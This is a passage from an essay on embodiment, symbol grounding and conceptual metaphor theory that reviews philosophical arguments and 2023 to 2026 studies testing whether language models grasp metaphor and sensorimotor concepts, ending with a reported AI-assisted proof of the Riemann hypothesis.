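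The idea has a precedent in the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its value from its differences from other words. Word2Vec, a program released in 2013, turned words into lists of numbers based on their neighbours in text. A review on the blog deontologistics, *Computation and its Connotations*, calls it "the clearest vindication of Saussurean structuralism". Piantadosi and Hill argue that, since a conceptual role consists of relations between internal states, nobody can tell whether a language model has a concept merely from knowing that it trained on text or that its task was to predict the next word. Researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

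Relations among words can leave open what a word refers to. The science writer Martin Gardner asked in the 1960s how anyone could explain to distant aliens, using only coded pulses, which side humans call left. The aliens could learn that left is the opposite of right and that the human heart lies slightly to the left. If they confused the two sides, they would picture a mirror-image human, and every sentence would still seem true. Physicists reported in 1957 that a certain radioactive decay favours one side. The aliens could use this to identify left, but they would have to run the experiment themselves. Similarly, a text-trained model could correctly report that left-handers tend to put good things on the left, but nothing in the relations among its words would settle which side that is.

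### Reference without a body

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask what connects a model's internal states to the world. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for at least five things: a connection to what a word refers to, a connection to the senses and movement, relations to other words, common ground between speakers, and support from known facts. In their view, Harnad's problem is about the first of these, and a system can have that connection without a body.

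Mollo and Millière rely on a family of theories in which an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. A frog, for example, has cells that respond to small moving specks because responding to flies fed its ancestors. Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's states such a function too. After the initial training on text, developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the network to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If raters prefer true answers about Paris, states that carry information about Paris survive training because of facts about Paris. Adding a camera to a model would not be enough to make its states about things, since the camera's signals would also need the right function.

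This is a reasonable reply to Harnad, but raters also reward answers that only sound right, so it is unclear which states have the function of tracking the world. It is a poor reply to Lakoff because the second step concerns what a person learns by burning a finger, and a state can be about heat without containing that knowledge.

Some writers who do not think understanding requires a body still deny that language models understand. *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) holds that a causal connection with an external world is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition. It still excludes language models, arguing that they do not treat their text as utterances with communicative intent. It cites Bender and Koller and a 2024 paper by Harnad in support.

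### What the text already contains

The third step assumes that more text adds only more words. The psychologist Max Louwerse disputed this in *Embodied Relations Are Encoded in Language* (2008). In an earlier experiment, people had decided more quickly that two words were related when "attic" appeared above "basement" on a screen than when it appeared below, which suggested that they were picturing a house. Louwerse found that writers also mention attics before basements more often than after them, and that this habit could explain the response times. In a later study, he and Rolf Zwaan used newspaper text to estimate roughly where American cities lie, which was possible because papers tend to discuss neighbouring cities together.

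Writing carries traces of its writers' bodies and surroundings. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the point more broadly. It accepts Chemero's observation that ChatGPT has no sensors or means of moving, but describes the training text as an "externalized embodied product of linguistic agency". A model trained on this text therefore learns from what embodied people have done, though not from doing anything itself.

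Louwerse's symbol interdependency hypothesis holds that words are connected to one another and some are also connected to perception, so people can often use the connections between words as a shortcut. He did not conclude that language is enough on its own. The hypothesis explains how a model could learn a lot from text but still miss some things. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, report such a gap.

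Harnad's later position is surprisingly close to this. In *Language Writ Large* (2024) he denies that ChatGPT understands, but admits that he did not expect it to perform so well and that nobody knows how it does. He suspects that language at the scale ChatGPT was trained on has built-in regularities that help, including some resemblance between the structure of sentences and the situations they describe. He still regards the model's verbal grounding as parasitic on the direct grounding of the people who write and read the text. In *Exchange with ChatGPT on the “Easy” and “Hard” Problem of Cognitive Science*, he defines grounding as the capacity to "do the right thing with the right kind of thing", usually after learning through the senses and movement how to tell that kind apart. He adds that grounding is not the same as feeling. A robot that could sort mushrooms as well as people do would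 therefore have some grounding, whether or not it felt anything.

### What a correct inference proves

A mapping is a set of correspondences, so text should be able to convey it. This counts against the expectation that models without bodies would fail at metaphor altogether, but it does not show that the source domain has any content for the model.

A language model that correctly explains "we're stuck", said of a relationship, may have no idea what a car is. Someone could be in a similar position after reading a long book about a "zeb", which carries two "lorns" and sometimes gets "vorned". When this happens, the lorns can try to unvorn it, stay inside and give up on arriving, or get out. The reader then learns that in love the couple are the lorns and the relationship is the zeb. If a couple's zeb gets vorned, the reader can draw all of Lakoff's conclusions about what the couple might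 do, without any idea what a zeb is.

The comparison gets weaker as the book gets longer. If it also explained what vorning does to the wheels, why planks help and why everyone should get out before pushing, a careful reader would realise that a zeb is a car and that vorning is getting stuck in mud. Harnad would say that the reader could do so only by having encountered cars or mud outside text, which a model never has. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that once a model has every relation, the only part of the concept it lacks is how mud feels. The two sides disagree about whether that feeling is part of the meaning of "stuck". The question seems to matter little for a couple deciding whether to separate.

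### When no result would count

If a critic calls every success imitation, no model's performance can refute the theory, but the theory also predicts nothing about models. The engineer Blaise Agüera y Arcas made this charge in defence of the models in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, writing that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". An interview published by the Poggio Lab reports his later view that language models have real intelligence rather than an imitation of it.

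Some critics cite failures that may not come from lacking a body. Kadambi and colleagues mention a display of a few dots marking a person's limbs, which people easily recognise as a human figure. A model shown a slightly rotated version called it a constellation. They offer this as a sign of what models without bodies lack, but they also expect more training and better architectures to fix such limitations. If ordinary training does fix this error, the missing body was not its cause.

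*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports a warning by Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, who call AI systems "decoys" because researchers may take success on a particular task as evidence of human-like cognition. Agüera y Arcas's position can also become unfalsifiable if its supporters count each success as understanding and attribute each failure to a model that is still too small.

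Both sides can do better. The origin claim alone implies little about models. If the structure claim is true and text transmits the structure, researchers should find something like the mappings in a model's internal states. The predictions differ most over whether source domains need content from the body:

| Test | If source domains need bodily content | If relations among words are enough |
|---|---|---|
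| Common metaphors, such as "we're stuck" | Success, since people have written the conclusions down | Success |
| New metaphors that turn on physical facts people rarely mention | Errors that persist as the text grows | Errors that shrink as the text grows |
| Judging how strongly a concept involves touch, taste or movement | A lasting difference from human judgements | A difference only where there is little text on the subject |
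| Adding images, sound or a robot's movements to the training | Better reasoning about abstract matters that people understand through the added experience | Little gain over text with the same information |

The first row does not distinguish the two sides, so a model that explains familiar idioms well is poor evidence for either. The last row needs a careful comparison, because pictures and movements also add facts that the text may have left out. The table omits Chemero's objection. If a system must care about its own survival before it can mean anything, none of these tests is relevant to whether a model understands, and his dispute with Agüera y Arcas is largely about what "understand" should mean.

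## Tests of language models, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models make the mistakes we would expect if source domains depend on bodily experience. Many of the models tested are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. Their successes still show what a system can learn without a body.

### Turtles, barometers and arrows

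Wicke (2023), in *LMs stand their Ground*, tested whether models interpret figurative sentences better or worse when the verb's meaning involves the human body more. Students in an earlier study had rated this involvement for each verb from 1 to 7, giving "dance" 6.5 and "fade" 2.36. Wicke tested eight models, the largest a version of GPT-3, on 1,438 phrases. For example, a model given "she dances like a turtle" had to choose between "she dances well" and "she dances poorly".

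GPT-3 did best, choosing correctly 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The four larger models did slightly better with more bodily verbs, although one might expect a system without a body to do worse with them. But the correlations were between 0.056 and 0.073, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the verb's rating accounts for at most about half of one per cent of the variation in the models' success. The ratings also don't measure quite the right thing. In the example, the woman really is dancing, and the source domain is the turtle, which nobody had rated for how bodily it was.

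In *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, Wicke and Wachowiak (2024) tested image schemas more directly by repeating three psychology experiments published between 1994 and 2001. In the first, Raymond Gibbs and colleagues asked 27 American students how strongly each of 32 phrases with "stand", such as "stand the test of time", relates to VERTICALITY, BALANCE and three other schemas. The second did the same for "on" with 24 students. In the third, 173 students matched each of 30 verbs to an arrow pointing up, down, left or right.

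GPT-4's ratings correlated with the students' at an average of 0.63 for the "stand" phrases and 0.55 for the "on" phrases. The larger of two Llama 2 models reached only 0.31 for "stand". GPT-4 also made some odd mistakes, such as rating "the barometer stands at 30 inches" 1 for VERTICALITY, where the students averaged 4.71. It gave "the clock stands on the mantle" 1 for BALANCE, against the students' 4.46, but 4 when it rated the phrase alongside "stand in awe". Some of its errors may therefore have come from rating one phrase at a time, while the students could compare them.

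GPT-4's judgments of whether a verb was horizontal or vertical matched people's best when the arrows were typed characters (a correlation of about 0.82). With the original pictures, the correlation fell to about 0.57, and two open models trained on images showed no correlation. Wicke and Wachowiak suggest that these models had learned from natural images and could not interpret abstract line drawings.

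The results for GPT-4 are what one would expect if the structure claim is true and models can learn that structure from text. GPT-4's training data may have included the original papers, but Wicke and Wachowiak doubt that the model could have extracted the results from them.

### A switch between literal and metaphorical

Ratings don't show whether a model uses anything like a schema when nobody asks about one. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal states. No published study seems to have looked there for CONTAINER or VERTICALITY themselves, but two studies from October 2026 look for related things.

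Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, studied how seven openly available models distinguish metaphorical from literal sentences. They had each model label sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" as literal or metaphorical, then copied part of its internal state from one sentence into the other. Copying only a small part of the state at the full stop changed the label in 64 to 84 per cent of new examples, depending on the model.

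The sentences covered eight areas, including temperature, taste and texture. A switch trained on all eight together generally worked better than one trained on a single area, so the models seem to have a fairly general way of marking metaphor. The researchers also used the switch to push a model towards metaphor while it was explaining a word. Llama 3.1 normally explained "icy", describing a pavement, as "extremely cold and slippery", but with the push it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". This worked in only 12 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the method.

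Conceptual metaphor theory is about links between particular domains, so a general switch is not a mapping. The icy pavement example is more interesting because the model went straight from cold to unfriendly, as AFFECTION IS WARMTH would predict. But "unfriendly" is also a dictionary sense of "icy", so the push may have selected that sense without the model drawing on anything it had learned about cold.

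To map journeys onto love, a model must also represent a pattern of relations separately from the things related, so that the same pattern can fit both travellers and lovers. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that models do this. They could infer unstated relationships, even when the researchers replaced familiar names with new ones. By disturbing the models' internal states, the researchers also found a representation of the relations that was separable from the identity of the things. However, the study did not involve metaphor, so it doesn't show that models map journeys onto love in this way.

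### Rating words for smell and movement

If text lacks bodily content, models should be worse at judging how much people experience a flower through smell or torso movements than at judging how pleasant it is. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from large groups of people. GPT-4's median correlation with people was 0.77 on seven features that don't name a sense or a body part, such as pleasantness and size, and 0.57 on eleven sensory and motor features. GPT-3.5's correlations were 0.64 and 0.35, respectively.

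In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues added two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. They also checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agree with each other. The table shows on how many features they found no evidence that it agreed less:

| Model | Trained on images | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
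|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. More text could fix the poor results if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

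Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4's largest gains over GPT-3.5 were on features connected with sight. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for the visual feature, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easily people can picture something. Ratings of touch also improved, though nobody had trained GPT-4 on touch. Across all 18 features, the strength of a feature's connection with sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

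But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and OpenAI has not published enough detail for anyone to separate the causes. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it did not match people on any sensory feature. Xu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore produce some of the gains that seemed to come from images.

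### What comes to mind for "justice"

Newer models do better at such ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, touch, movement and emotion. The best model's average correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, and larger models generally did better. The highest score one could expect is about 0.89, because people don't fully agree with each other.

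The models did much worse when they had to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. They compared how often each kind came up for each noun in the models' answers and in people's. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. All the models gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different nouns.

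People answered about German nouns, while the models got English translations, which may explain part of the gap. But a second experiment with other words and categories gave a similar result, with 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people.

The models appear to contain some of the information they leave out. In two versions of Google's Gemma 3, the researchers found internal features whose activity rose and fell with human ratings. For most of the 14 dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the ratings. When they amplified a feature connected with social life, the model's answers became more social.

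Chlapanis and colleagues think more text and larger models are unlikely to close the gap. The shortage of inner states also fits the view of Kadambi and colleagues that models lack anything like a bodily condition to monitor. But the shortage could instead result from developers training chatbots to give informative answers. A chatbot asked about "justice" may offer "law" rather than "anger" because raters preferred answers of that sort. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the experiment on models without this extra training.

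### This plate and that plate

In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) tested whether language models know how easily a speaker can reach the thing they call "this" or "that", which writers rarely spell out. In one question, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table that holds three plates of fruit. One of them says to eat "that plate", and the reader has to work out which plates remain.

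The researchers asked 160 English speakers and 160 Chinese speakers such questions. When "this" and "that" were the only clues, 97 per cent of the answers took the missing plate to be the one at a particular end of the table. English speakers distinguished "this" from "that" reliably, but about a third kept to their own viewpoint when the other person was speaking. Chinese speakers switched viewpoint easily, but were evenly split over which end the Chinese word for "that" referred to. Answers from five 2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not reflect the contrast between near and far, and did not differ between the two languages.

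The models probably did not fail for lack of bodily knowledge. Dictionaries explain that "this" refers to the nearer thing, so the rule was almost certainly in the models' training data, but they could not apply it to a table described in words. A better test would use a mapping that people learn from their bodies rather than their language, such as left-handers' association of good with the left. Nobody seems to have tried this with models, and it would be hard to do well because current models have probably been trained on text about that association.

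### Explaining metaphors, and reasoning with them

*Unveiling LLMs' Metaphorical Understanding* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 to 25 per cent of seven models' interpretations of metaphors were "conceptually irrelevant". These percentages appear to come from a measure of distance rather than a count of misread metaphors. The researchers turned each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings were close together. They measured how far a model's interpretation lay from a plane through three reference sentences, two written by people and one by a model. The average distances ranged from 0.18 to 0.29.

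Their examples show how hard it is to interpret these distances. "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" meant that the monks were not honourable. A model's interpretation, that they had the privilege of legal representation, was wrong and had a distance of 0.79. But "I have a very large appetite" is a good interpretation of "I have the appetite of an elephant", and it had a distance of 0.14. A model could therefore average close to 0.2 while getting most of the metaphors right.

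Ye and colleagues also asked models for 20 substitutes for a metaphorical word, with and without its sentence. The two lists overlapped by 65 to 80 per cent, which the researchers take as evidence that models rely on the word and make little use of the context. But as they describe the measure, a single shared word counts as complete overlap. They also give no figure for people, who might well suggest "petitioned" for "appealed" with or without the sentence.

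Lakoff holds that metaphor is a means of reasoning, so a model might reason better if told to map one domain onto another. *Conceptual Metaphor Theory as a Prompting Paradigm for Large Language Models* (Kramer, 2025) tested this on four small models. The prompts explained source and target domains and gave worked examples, such as "time is money". The 100 tasks included interpreting metaphors and explaining technical subjects by analogy. Kramer reports that the prompts improved the answers overall, but unevenly. For example, Gemma 2 had trouble with some metaphor tasks, and Mistral improved little at identifying mappings.

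A larger model, Llama 3.3, graded the answers from 1 to 5. The grading prompt labelled one answer as the baseline and the other as using the theory, so the grader could have favoured the second because of its label. Some criteria also rewarded answers for identifying source and target domains, which the instructions had told the models to do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small models can follow such instructions, but poor evidence that metaphors help them reason.

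### Mathematics without a body

In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez extended the theory to mathematics, its hardest case. They argue that people build mathematics out of bodily metaphors, treating addition as putting collections of objects together or taking further steps along a path, and sets as containers. *Towards a Neurosymbolic Reasoning System Grounded in Schematic Representations* (2025) similarly traces "2 ∈ N", the statement that 2 is a natural number, to the experience of putting things into cups and buckets.

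More advanced ideas come from combining such metaphors. If numbers are points on a line, then multiplying by −1 moves each number to the opposite side of zero, as a half turn around zero would. Two quarter turns make a half turn, so Lakoff and Núñez explain *i*, the number whose square is −1, as a quarter turn, which takes a number off the line and into a plane.

If even mathematics depends on bodily experience in this way, one might expect a system without a body to get stuck when it has to go beyond what people have written. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and is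 extended to points *s* across the plane just described. It states that every point where the function equals zero lies on a single vertical line, apart from a well-understood series of exceptions. The positions of the points on that line determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out.

Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result by computer in *Alpöge/Claude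 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude can do mathematics of the highest order, although it has no sensorimotor system and has never walked along a path or turned around. This is strong evidence against the reuse claim as an account of what abstract reasoning requires, though the claim could still be true of how people reason, for example when a mathematician thinks about a line.

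The proof does not show where Claude's concepts came from. Claude learned mathematics from the writings of people with bodies, and people posed the problem, which is about points on a line in a plane. Lakoff and Núñez could reply that Claude inherited the metaphors and extended them, much as Kim learned to use touch words from what others told her. Lean's check does not settle the question either, because it confirms only that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean would accept the same proof if someone consistently replaced "line" and "zero" with "zeb" and "lorn".

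Mathematics also suits a system that learns from text. A mathematical definition states everything a proof may assume about an object, whereas nobody has written down everything a person knows about a sandwich wrapper. So a model could be excellent at number theory and still lack some of the physical knowledge that Glenberg and Jones had in mind.

A more telling experiment would be to start a system from axioms, with no human proofs or textbooks, and see which concepts it developed. If it came up with something like the number line, that would suggest the idea comes more from mathematics than from human bodies. If it made as much progress with quite different concepts, Lakoff and Núñez could still be right that human mathematics comes from bodily metaphors, but those metaphors would be only one way of doing mathematics.
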